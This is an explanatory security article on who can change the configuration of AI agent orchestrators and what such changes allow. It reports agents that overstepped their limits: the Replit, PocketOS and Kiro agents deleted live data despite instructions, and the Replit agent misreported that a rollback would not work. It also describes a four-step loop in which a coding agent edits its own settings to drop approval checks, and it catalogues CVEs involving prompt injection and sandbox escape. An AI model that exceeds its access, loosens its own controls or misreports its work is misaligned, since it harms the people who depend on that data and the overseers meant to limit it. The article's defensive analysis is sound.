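# Write access to the configuration of AI agent orchestration tools: permissions, exposure and controls

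## Orchestration tools and their configuration

An AI agent is a program in which a language model proposes actions, such as looking up an order or editing a file, and other software carries them out. That software, called the orchestration tool or orchestrator, runs agents and workflows and connects them to models, tools, data and credentials. Its configuration is the stored settings, workflow definitions, tool lists, prompts, credentials and model addresses that determine what it does.

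A language model only produces text. The orchestrator acts on some of that text by making payments, sending emails and deleting files, so anyone who can change its configuration has considerable power over the systems it acts on. A write path is any way for a person, program or agent to make such a change, such as an editing screen, a programming interface or a file in a shared folder. A party's effective authority is its own permissions plus those of every runtime whose configuration it can change. For example, an intern who can edit a workflow that uses the finance department's database password can, in effect, reach the finance database, even if the intern's own account has few permissions.

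### One request, from trigger to effect

A hypothetical company uses an orchestrator to answer customer email. The deployment has 12 workflows, such as refunds, order tracking and address changes, 20 stored credentials for the systems those workflows use, and 15 staff with permission to edit the workflows. It also has one model gateway, a proxy that passes requests from applications to AI model providers and holds the providers' keys. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund.

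The email's arrival triggers the refund workflow. The orchestrator assembles a request for the model from the customer's message, a prompt that someone on the support team wrote months ago, and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. It then sends the request to the gateway, whose address is in the orchestrator's settings. The gateway adds the provider's key and forwards the request.

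The model returns a tool call, a structured piece of text with the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount, say €40. The model does not issue the refund itself. The orchestrator checks the call against its approval rules, which in this company let refunds under €50 through and hold larger ones behind an approval prompt, a request for a person's consent before an agent acts. The €40 refund passes, so the orchestrator takes the payment company's key from its credential store, where it keeps keys, tokens and passwords for connected systems, and uses the key to order the refund. The payment company checks the key and moves the money. The orchestrator sends the result back to the model, which drafts a reply, and the orchestrator mails that reply using a second credential.

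The payment company receives only an order with a valid key and has no contact with the customer, the model or the author of the prompt. If one of the 15 people with edit access raised the approval limit from €50 to €5,000, the order would not show the change.

Real products follow much the same loop. Many of them connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* defines as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Plug into a real host* traces a question about weather alerts in Texas through the code editor VS Code in six steps, ending with the tool's result and the written answer. The user doesn't name a tool. The model picks one based on its name, description and input schema, and the editor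 holds the call until the user approves it. Changing a tool's description can therefore change which tool the model picks.

The weather tool only reads data, but most agent tool usage now goes to tools that act on the world. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which the share of usage going to these "action" tools rose from 27% to 65%.

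### Four kinds of orchestrator

Code frameworks are libraries that programmers use to write their own agents. In LangGraph, the programmer lays out the agent as a graph whose nodes do the work and whose connections determine what runs next. Much of the configuration is therefore the application's own source code. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, compared LangGraph with three other frameworks and cautioned that support for tool restrictions or approvals does not mean a framework enforces them automatically. LangGraph can pause for a person's consent, for instance, but the programmer has to add the pause. They also noted that an agent's name or session number does not prove who is making a request.

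Visual workflow builders, such as n8n and Langflow, let people without much programming experience assemble workflows from ready-made steps. The invented support deployment uses one. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that more than 230,000 organizations use n8n, which stores credentials for every system it connects to and encrypts them all with a single key. The n8n components that evaluate formulas inside workflow steps, run workflows and store credentials share one process, with no isolation between them. Cohen and Fogel, who work for the security company Pillar Security, regard this as the common pattern among orchestration platforms.

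Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor work on a programmer's own machine, where they read and edit files and run commands. Their runtime identity, the account whose permissions an orchestrator or agent runs with, is usually the programmer's own login. They take their configuration from files in the user's home directory and the project folder. Anthropic's settings reference for Claude Code, as of June 2026, distinguishes four scopes. Managed settings, which an organization's administrators deploy, override everything else. Next come a user's local settings for one project, then the settings that a project's collaborators share, then the user's general preferences, so a shared project file can override a personal preference. Permission rules are an exception, because Claude Code merges them across scopes.

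Model gateways do not usually run agents, but they belong here because every prompt and reply passes through them and they hold the keys whose use is billed. LiteLLM's *YAML configuration* describes a file that gives each model a public name, the name of the model that actually handles the request, a server address and a key. Applications request a model by its public name and do not need the other details. With a database attached, LiteLLM can also issue its own "virtual keys" to applications and track their spending.

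### What counts as configuration

Configuration covers more than a settings page. Seven kinds of configuration entry recur in the faults and controls described in later sections. The product examples below come from Anthropic's and LiteLLM's documentation, Model Context Protocol, and Cohen and Fogel.

| Kind of entry | What it determines | Example in a product | In the support deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
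| Approval rules | Which actions need a person's consent | Claude Code's "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules | The €50 refund limit |
| Tool and MCP server lists | What an agent can call | Cursor's MCP file in a project folder | The refund tool |
| Workflow definitions | Which steps run, in what order, on what data | An n8n workflow with formulas in its fields | The 12 workflows |
| Prompts | The standing instructions to the model | Claude Code's CLAUDE.md files | The support team's refund prompt |
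| Credentials | Which outside systems accept the orchestrator's calls | n8n's stored cloud keys and database passwords | The 20 stored credentials |
| Model addresses | Which server receives prompts and writes replies | LiteLLM's `api_base` | The address of the gateway |
| Network settings | Which outside hosts an agent's commands can reach | Claude Code's allowed and denied domains | Limits on outgoing connections |

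Whoever runs the server at the model address receives every customer's message and writes the replies, including tool calls. Changing the address can therefore give an outsider much the same control over the agent as rewriting its prompt, but few people would think to guard the address like a password.

It can also be hard to tell which configuration is in force. LiteLLM can keep settings in both a file and a database, and the two may disagree. According to LiteLLM, since version 1.103.0 the file takes precedence for any general setting it declares, and the gateway rejects changes to those settings from the administration screen. In earlier versions the database took precedence, so an administrator could correct a value in the file, restart the gateway and still be running the old value. The list of models still follows a different rule. If someone adds a model through the administration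 screen under a name that the file already uses, the gateway keeps both and divides requests between them. A reviewer who reads only the file would miss the server behind the added model. Turning off database storage of models removes the ambiguity, but administrators lose the convenience of managing models through the screen.

Claude Code reloads its settings files when they change, so most edits, including edits to permissions, take effect in the current session. Only a few settings, such as the default model, require a restart.

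### Entries that start programs

A good number of the entries in an orchestrator's settings file contain commands that the software runs, though many people would treat the file as data that the software only reads to adjust its behavior.

The MCP server list is the most common case. Model Context Protocol describes how a host application attaches a local server by launching a command as a child process and exchanging messages with it through standard input and output. VS Code, Claude Code and Cursor all take the same command and arguments, but the user enters them in a different place in each. The command in the tutorial starts a small weather server, but the same field could hold a different command. VS Code asks the user to trust a new server before it starts, which gives them a chance to stop an unwanted change, provided they read the entry. For a remote MCP server, the entry is a web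 address, and the program runs on someone else's machine.

Claude Code has several more settings of this sort. Hooks are commands that run at set points in a session. The `apiKeyHelper` entry names a script that Claude Code executes in a shell to obtain a key for the model. The `statusLine` entry, which customizes the status line on the screen, can also name a script to produce the text. Anthropic documents it in the same table as the settings for language and progress indicator wording, and a reviewer skimming a proposed change could easily mistake it for a cosmetic setting.

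These commands normally run under the orchestrator's runtime identity. They start without any decision by the model, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does not stop them. Unless another control prevents it, anyone who can write such a setting can run a program with the orchestrator's access. Editing a workflow in a visual builder has a similar effect, because the builder evaluates the workflow's formulas as code.

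### Terms for attacks and faults

Prompt injection is text in a request or document that leads an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, separates direct injection, which overrides the system prompt, from indirect injection, which comes in through external sources. Lazer and colleagues tested indirect injection by asking an agent to summarize a project report containing a planted instruction to read a secret file, which the agent had a tool to read. Across their twelve experiments, adversarial inputs induced unauthorized tool calls. All the agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results provide little evidence of how often current models would comply.

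Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run chosen commands on someone else's machine over a network. A CVE number is a public identifier for one vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, with scores of 9.0 and above counting as critical. The KEV catalog, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. A vulnerability can have a very high score without having been exploited, so it may never appear in the catalog.

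### Configuration changes in the OWASP and MITRE classifications

Two public classifications help security teams name these problems, and only one of them has an entry for changes to agent configuration.

ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the American nonprofit MITRE. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records the addition of "Modify AI Agent Configuration" in October 2025, one of 14 techniques and subtechniques from a collaboration with the security company Zenity. The entry, MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, covers changing system prompts, knowledge sources and tool settings, and disabling human oversight. According to the entry, an attacker would do this because the change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. In the support deployment, one edit to the gateway's model address would affect all 12 workflows.

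MITRE grades techniques by the evidence for them, from "feasible" in research through "demonstrated" in a realistic exercise to "realized" in an actual attack. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists this one as "demonstrated".

Three other MITRE entries are easy to confuse with the one on changing an agent's configuration. *Discover AI Agent Configuration* covers reading the settings, which an attacker can sometimes do just by asking the agent what tools it has. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tampering with a tool that the agent already uses. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers tampering with the agent's memory and conversations. The same malicious sentence would count as context poisoning if an attacker got it into the agent's memory, and as a configuration change if the attacker wrote it into the system prompt.

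The other classification is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published on December 9, 2025 (OWASP, 2025). It was still the current edition in early December 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) sets out the ten categories with examples. The categories mostly describe what goes wrong in an agent's behaviour or surroundings, and a configuration change can contribute to several of them. The closest fit is ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which covers poisoned tools and prompts that an agent loads from elsewhere. SC Media classes as ASI04 a demonstration in which Pillar Security hid instructions in the rules files that steer coding assistants.

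That category suits settings that arrive from outside, but it fits the support deployment's 15 editors less well, because an employee who misuses a legitimate right to edit a workflow has not poisoned a supply chain. ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, is closer, though Sotiropoulos explains it mainly through agents that inherit or pass on credentials they should not have. A team that uses only the OWASP list could therefore cover all ten headings without asking who can edit its workflows.

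## Permissions the tools hold, and what write access adds

How much someone gains by editing a workflow depends on what the workflow can already do. They gain little if it only reads a weather feed, but if it holds database passwords and can run commands, they may get access to most of what the company has connected to it.

The table lists what each kind of orchestrator typically reads, writes and executes, and the default behaviour of one product of each kind. The defaults for Claude Code and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents in code, come from Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026. Those for n8n and LiteLLM come from Cohen and Fogel and from LiteLLM's documentation.

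| Kind of orchestrator | Reads | Writes | Executes | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code frameworks | Files, databases and cloud services open to the application's account | The same systems, through tools the programmer supplies; its own settings only if a tool can edit them | The programmer's functions, other agents, and shell commands if the programmer adds a shell tool | Agent SDK: denies calls that need approval unless the developer has arranged for it |
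| Visual workflow builders | Databases, mailboxes and cloud services, through stored credentials | Records in those systems; its own workflows and credential store | Formulas and code inside steps, other workflows, agents | n8n: one process evaluates formulas, runs workflows and stores credentials |
| Coding agents | Project files, and often the user's other files | Project files, sometimes including its own settings | Shell commands, and through them databases, cloud services and other agents | Claude Code: runs most actions without a prompt, with checks by a second model |
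| Model gateways | Every prompt and reply | Spending records; its own model list and keys, where administrators allow it | Requests to model providers, usually no shell commands | LiteLLM: uses the provider keys in its file; issues virtual keys only with a database attached |

Claude Code's default permission mode now depends on whether the session is interactive. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Manual approval was not a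 strong check either. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of the prompts, so they may not be reading them closely, although the figure does not show how many of the accepted actions were harmful.

Since version 2.1.302, scripts and Agent SDK programs that set no mode start in Manual mode. With nobody there to answer a prompt, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has listed the tool as approved or supplied a function that decides call by call. Anthropic explains that calls to a listed tool normally skip the function, so a developer who uses both may have fewer calls checked than they expect.

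Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also describes a mode that skips nearly all checks, which the company recommends only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Unless a session allows this mode, Claude Code does not automatically approve writes to protected locations such as its own settings folder.

### Runtime identity and ambient authority

An orchestrator's runtime identity gives it ambient authority, meaning it can do whatever its account can do, whether or not the task requires it. When a coding agent runs a command under a programmer's login, the operating system checks whether the programmer's account has permission, but not whether the programmer typed the command or would have wanted it. Each tool call therefore inherits all the host process's permissions unless something restricts them first.

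The cloud hosting company Railway gives an example in its setup guide for coding agents. After one installation command, the agent reports that Railway's tools are ready, "signed in as you". The agent can then deploy an application without further setup, and Railway's servers receive its requests under the user's name.

An instruction in a prompt doesn't remove any of this authority. Suppose the support team adds "never touch the finance database" to a workflow's prompt. The model becomes less likely to propose a query to that database, but the password still works, so any query it does propose will succeed. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file shape what the model tries to do, while the software's permission rules determine what it can do.

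An agent can also lose track of an instruction partway through a task. *Otto Support*, by the security testing company Bishop Fox, describes a case from February 2026. An agent connected to an AI alignment director's inbox lost track of a prompt that required confirmation before destructive actions, and began planning to delete old emails in bulk. The director tried to stop it from a phone but failed.

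Rules that software enforces are more dependable than prompts, though some have gaps. Claude Code matches shell command rules against the text of the command, so a rule that blocks one way of writing a command can miss another. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names. For limits that do not depend on wording, the company recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach. Taking the database password away from the account also works, whatever the model writes.

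### The effective-authority rule

If a party can write one runtime's configuration, that runtime may be able to write another's. Working out the party's effective authority can therefore take more than one round of adding permissions, repeated until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, which are not an established notation, let P(x) be the permissions that a party or runtime x holds directly. Then, for a party x:

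A₀ = P(x)

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ together with P(r), for every runtime r whose configuration Aₙ allows x to write

The effective authority of x is the first Aₙ that equals Aₙ₊₁. The process always ends because each round can only add permissions and an organization has a finite number of them.

In the invented support deployment, one of the 15 editors is an employee with no database account. This employee can read the support inbox and edit the order-tracking workflow, which has a password for the orders database and can save files to a shared folder. The address-change workflow loads its prompt and tool list from the same folder, and it can alter customer records.

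| Round | What the employee can reach | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The support inbox; the order-tracking workflow's configuration | The employee's own permissions |
| 1 | Also the orders database and the shared folder | The order-tracking workflow can use both |
| 2 | Also the customer records | The folder holds the address-change workflow's configuration |
| 3 | Nothing more | The address-change workflow cannot write any other configuration |

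An administrator would not find this employee in the database's list of users, which has an entry for the workflow's login but none for the 15 people who can edit workflows. To find out who can reach the orders, the administrator would have to combine that list with the orchestrator's list of editors and the permissions on the shared folder. In most companies, different people manage each of these.

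The example assumes that each workflow can use only its own credentials. In a builder without that isolation, such as n8n, the relevant runtime for an edit that can run code is the whole orchestrator, so round 1 would add all 20 stored credentials instead of one.

Effective authority is an upper limit on what someone can do by changing configuration. If a second person has to approve every edit, the employee cannot get past round 0 alone. If the employee can change only the wording of a prompt, the gain depends on what that wording can get the model to do. The rule also leaves out prompt injection through ordinary input. A customer who emails the support address has no write path, but a cleverly worded message might still lead the agent to misuse its permissions.

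In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user with no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request. Hardy's user had to misdirect the compiler on each run, but one change to an orchestrator's configuration can misdirect every later run, including runs that other people start.

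### Two cases from Google's cloud

Large cloud providers also give agents identities with broad permissions by default. *Double Agents*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google Cloud service that hosts agents customers have written in code. Each hosted agent had access to a "service agent", an account that Google manages so that its service can reach the customer's resources.

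In this case, the writable part was the agent's own code. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that exposed the service agent's credentials. Using those credentials, and no further permissions, they could list and read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project. An employee allowed to deploy agents but not to read the company's files could have done the same, as could an outsider who persuaded the company to deploy a ready-made agent containing such a tool.

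The researchers also used the credentials to download private Google software images that form the core of the Vertex AI service and that ordinary customer accounts could not open. They found a list of other images they had not known about. In the Google-managed project that hosted the agent, they found deployment files that named further internal storage. They tried to open one of those locations but lacked permission.

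Unit 42 raised two further concerns but did not show that an attacker could exploit them. Google stored the agent's code in pickle, a Python file format that can run commands when a program loads it, so someone who could alter the file might gain lasting control of the agent, though the researchers did not test this. The credentials' OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services a token can be used with, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. Reaching someone's mail would also have required a separate permission, which Google does not grant by default.

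Google responded by documenting more clearly which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also confirmed that the default service agent could not alter the production images, so one customer's agent could not use it to tamper with the software that runs everyone else's. Google advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. This advice helps only customers who follow it, and a team trying out its first agent is likely to keep the default. Google has since changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

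The second case needed a much smaller right than deploying code. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* describes a flaw in Dialogflow, Google's service for building conversational agents, that affected how these agents authenticated their calls to tools. Anyone with the permission `dialogflow.tools.update` could change a tool's connection settings. When a conversation triggered the tool, Dialogflow read those settings and made the call under the identity of its service agent, which had broad permissions across Google Cloud. A person who could edit a tool could therefore also start programs that the customer hosted on two other Google services, Cloud Functions and Cloud Run, without having permission to use either.

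Tenable, also a security company, reported the flaw on June 10, 2025. Google paid a bounty in August and marked the problem as fixed on October 11, and Tenable published its findings on October 23. The text of Tenable's advisory describes the flaw as critical, but its risk rating is "Low". Either label could be right for a given customer, depending on what they ran on the two services and who could edit tools.

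An administrator would have had trouble seeing this from the list of roles. Google Cloud's *Access control* describes one role that can edit most of an agent's data, and custom roles that administrators can create with permissions for tools alone. Both kinds of role seem to apply only within Dialogflow.

The same documentation describes a safer arrangement for storage. When a Dialogflow request reads or writes files in Cloud Storage, the service acts on the caller's behalf, so the caller needs permission for the files as well as for Dialogflow. If tool calls had worked this way, there would have been no service agent permissions to borrow. This arrangement doesn't fully work for chatbots, because a member of the public asking about a parcel has no account in the company's cloud. The agent needs some identity of its own to look up the order, and what matters in practice is how much that identity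 can do.

### Damage without an attacker

Excessive permissions also cause harm without an attacker. Bishop Fox calls this problem "excessive agency" and argues that it usually comes from giving an agent more tools than its task requires, rather than from a bug in any one tool.

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware, and the agent had instructions to make no more changes without explicit permission. Only those instructions enforced the "code freeze", and the agent could still write to the database.

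Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Lemkin relied on this claim, which was wrong, but managed to restore the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and said that the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically. Replit also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly, because an agent working on the development copy then has no permission to change the live one.

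A similar accident in April 2026 involved a permission that the customer did not know the agent had. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's systems. In an unrelated file it found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletions, and the agent used it to delete the production database in nine seconds.

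The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane says the rules the agent listed were consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's project rules. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to come from the systems an agent connects to.

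Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API accepted it as it would have accepted one from a deployment script. Users could undo deletions made in the web dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but acknowledged that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion. But because these limits restrict where a token works rather than what it can do, a production token meant only for managing domains might still have been able to delete production data.

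Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, as quoted by Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Either way, the agent had the same effective authority, because it could read the file and anyone who can read a token can use it. The token's permissions should therefore have been counted as the agent's from the day someone saved the token there. A review that counts only the credentials a company has deliberately assigned to an agent will underestimate the agent's permissions.

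PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups, which the deletion had not reached.

Amazon responded differently from Replit and Railway after a disruption at AWS, its cloud division, in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, deleted and recreated an environment after engineers let it make changes unsupervised. The newspaper's report, summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, put the outage at 13 hours and described at least one other incident. It also said that the tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not require a second person's review.

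Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that AI was not the cause. It said that the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that the second incident never happened. The company argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem if someone had used any other developer tool or worked by hand. Gizmodo quoted the company as telling the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence".

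The two explanations are largely compatible. Amazon did not deny that engineers were using Kiro, and excess permissions do no damage until someone or something uses them. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, though an engineer might have hesitated to fix a bug that way. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, a remedy that applies in both cases.

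## Agents that can edit their own settings

The agents at Replit and PocketOS had too many permissions from the start. An agent can also gain permissions partway through a task if it can write to the file that sets its limits.

Suppose a programmer at the support company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The programmer lets the agent edit files in the project folder freely, since that is its job, but wants to approve every shell command. The rule about shell commands is in a settings file, and that file is in the project folder too. Four steps are then enough to remove the rule:

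1. The agent edits the settings file so that shell commands no longer need approval. The orchestrator allows the edit because the file is in the project folder.
2. The orchestrator detects the change and reloads the file, as Claude Code does for most of its settings.
3. The agent proposes a shell command.
4. The orchestrator checks the command against the new rules and runs it without an approval prompt.

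The session log would show a permitted edit followed by a permitted command, and the programmer might notice only that the prompts had stopped.

The loop is dangerous because the agent can write to the file that limits it. Immediate reloading speeds the loop up, but a setting that takes effect at the next restart has the same result. Instead of loosening a rule, the agent can add one of the settings that start programs, without proposing a shell command. The program it starts may run outside the sandbox even if the agent's own commands run inside one.

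An agent that can edit its own settings can remove the limits they impose, so its effective authority should include everything it could do without those limits. For a coding agent on a programmer's machine, that is usually everything the programmer's login can do. Counting only what the current settings allow would leave out what the agent gains from being able to edit them.

Keeping settings in the project folder lets collaborators share them along with the code and lets the agent edit them when users want it to, for instance to add an MCP server. Moving every setting out of the agent's reach would make both harder.

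### Faults in Roo Code, Cursor and Claude Code

Researchers have found this loop, or a close variant, in several coding agents. The table lists ten published faults in three products. Anyone using a version older than the one under "Fixed in" should assume that it has the fault.

| Fault | Product | What the agent could write | What acted on it | Fixed in | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53098 | Roo Code | Roo Code's own configuration files | Roo Code | 3.20.3 | Rated "moderate" |
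| CVE-2025-53536 | Roo Code | VS Code's settings files | VS Code | 3.22.6 | 8.1 |
| CVE-2025-54130 | Cursor | A new editor settings file | Cursor | 1.3.9 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | A new MCP server list | Cursor | 1.3.9 | 8.5 or 8.6 |
| CVE-2025-58372 | Roo Code | VS Code's workspace files | VS Code | 3.26.0 | 8.1 |
| CVE-2025-59944 | Cursor | Protected files such as the MCP server list | Cursor | 1.7 | 7.3 |
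| CVE-2026-25725 | Claude Code | A new Claude Code settings file | Claude Code, after a restart | 2.1.2 | 7.7 or 10.0 |
| CVE-2026-26268 | Cursor | Git's settings for the project | Git | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-48124 | Cursor | Claude Code's local settings file | Cursor | 3.0.0 | 8.5 |
| CVE-2026-50548 | Cursor | Files outside the project folder | Programs outside the sandbox | 3.0 | Rated "critical" |

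Roo Code was an open-source coding agent that ran inside VS Code. Users could let it write to files without asking for approval, an option that was off by default. At first, this option also let the agent write to Roo Code's own configuration files. According to *CVE-2025-53098*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, the developers fixed this by requiring users to opt in separately before the agent could change those files without approval.

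The fix did not cover the settings of VS Code, the program that Roo Code ran inside. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025) describes how an attacker who could get instructions to the agent could make it write to VS Code's settings files if the user had turned on automatic approval. One of those settings names the program that VS Code starts to check PHP code for errors, so changing it could make VS Code start a different program. Several other methods could achieve the same result.

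Roo Code then protected the folder where VS Code usually keeps a project's settings, but VS Code can also read settings from a separate workspace file. *CVE-2025-58372* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that this file lacked the same protection. An agent could write tasks into the file, and VS Code might run them when the user next opened the workspace.

All three Roo Code faults came from using a file's name or location to decide whether a write was safe. Safety depended instead on which programs would read the file and what they would do with it. VS Code treated the workspace file much like the protected folder, so protecting only the folder left the same effect available through the workspace file.

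Cursor's protection had a different gap. Its agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, as many settings files do), but not to create one or to write other files in the project folder. If a project had no MCP server list, the agent could therefore add one, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) explains that an attacker could use this to run code on the user's machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) describes the same problem with the editor's settings file. Because the check covered only edits, a project without these files was more exposed than one that already had them.

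Cursor's check also came too late. Users could accept or reject the agent's suggested edits, but Cursor saved suggested changes to the server list immediately and acted on them before the user had decided, so rejecting a change did not stop it from running. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* attributes this finding to Aim Labs, which discovered the MCP fault. SecurityWeek gives the fixed version as 1.3 and INCIBE as 1.3.9, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum.

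Another gap turned up in October 2025. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* explains that Cursor's check for protected files was case-sensitive. Many computers treat names that differ only in capitalization as the same file. On those machines, a differently capitalized name could get past the check and still reach the file.

Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a related 2025 fault in GitHub Copilot, with a severity score of 7.8. Hostile text could lead Copilot to change a project's settings without the user's approval and then run code.

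There is little evidence that attackers used any of these faults. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* found no known exploitation of the Cursor MCP fault on August 5, 2025, but the entry was published that same day. For CVE-2025-53536 in Roo Code, Tenable lists an estimated exploitation probability of about 0.06%. Such estimates cover the coming month and apply to attacks in general, so they are of little use for judging the risk to one company whose agent reads messages from strangers.

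### The same fault in 2026

The gap between editing and creating a file reappeared in Claude Code's sandbox. *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a sandbox that let commands write to the folder holding Claude Code's settings. The sandbox made one settings file read-only but did not protect the project's shared settings file if it did not exist when Claude Code started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks, which are commands that Claude Code would run after a restart, outside the sandbox and with the user's permissions.

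The severity scores for this fault differ widely. NVD shows a score of 7.7 from GitHub, while *CVE-2026-25725*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, lists 10.0, the maximum. GitHub used version 4.0 of the CVSS scale, and the Croatian score appears to come from an earlier version. A team that prioritizes patches by score alone could rank the fault first or much lower, depending on which database it uses.

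Two of the 2026 faults in Cursor involved files that belonged to other software. One concerned the settings of Git, the version control program that most programmers use. According to the security company Intruder, Cursor did not properly protect these settings, so an agent under an attacker's influence could write to them. Git can run commands automatically at certain points, such as when a programmer saves a new version of the code, and it would run them outside Cursor's sandbox.

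The other file was Claude Code's local settings file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), Cursor could run hooks it found there without asking the user specifically about them. Cursor's agent could create the file itself, and the hooks would run when its turn ended. Claude Code's own sandbox had protected this same file in the earlier case. A product that reads a competitor's settings therefore has to protect those files as well as its own.

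In the remaining case, the agent could extend the area it was allowed to write to. Cursor's sandbox let a command write to the folder it was running in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) records that the agent could influence which folder that was, so it could reach files that were normally off limits. Keeping settings outside the writable area would not have been enough, because the agent had some control over the boundary.

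Settings need careful guarding even when the agent's job is to write code that someone will run. A programmer can read that code or test it in a sandbox first, but programs often act on settings as soon as they read them, with the programmer's full permissions, so there may be no point at which anyone would think to check the settings.

### Whether current versions still allow such writes

Roo Code is no longer maintained. In April 2026, Roo Code (2026) announced that it would archive the extension on May 15, after more than 3 million downloads. A fault disclosed later in the extension's handling of MCP servers affects versions up to 3.51.1, and exploit details are public. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-81835* quotes the developers: "we don't encourage anyone to use it." A fix is unlikely, so anyone who still has the extension should remove it.

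Cursor 3.0 and later versions fix all the Cursor faults in the table. However, Cursor had already fixed this kind of fault several times, and researchers kept finding another file or another way to reach it, so there is little reason to assume that 3.0 closed the last route.

In August 2026, Microsoft fixed a fault in VS Code that let hostile text make the agent run commands without asking for confirmation. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-70335 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* lists 1.132.1 as the fixed version. Microsoft does not say in the advisory whether the agent had to change a setting first, so this may not be another example of the loop. Microsoft knew of no attacks when it published the advisory but considered exploitation "more likely".

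Claude Code can still write to its own settings, but normally not without a check. In auto mode, most edits inside the project folder skip review by a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that programmers can review these edits through version control. That review would come too late for a setting that takes effect at once. Claude Code's settings folder is a protected location, so edits to it are not exempt from the second model's review, and that model is instructed by default to block changes to the agent's own permission settings.

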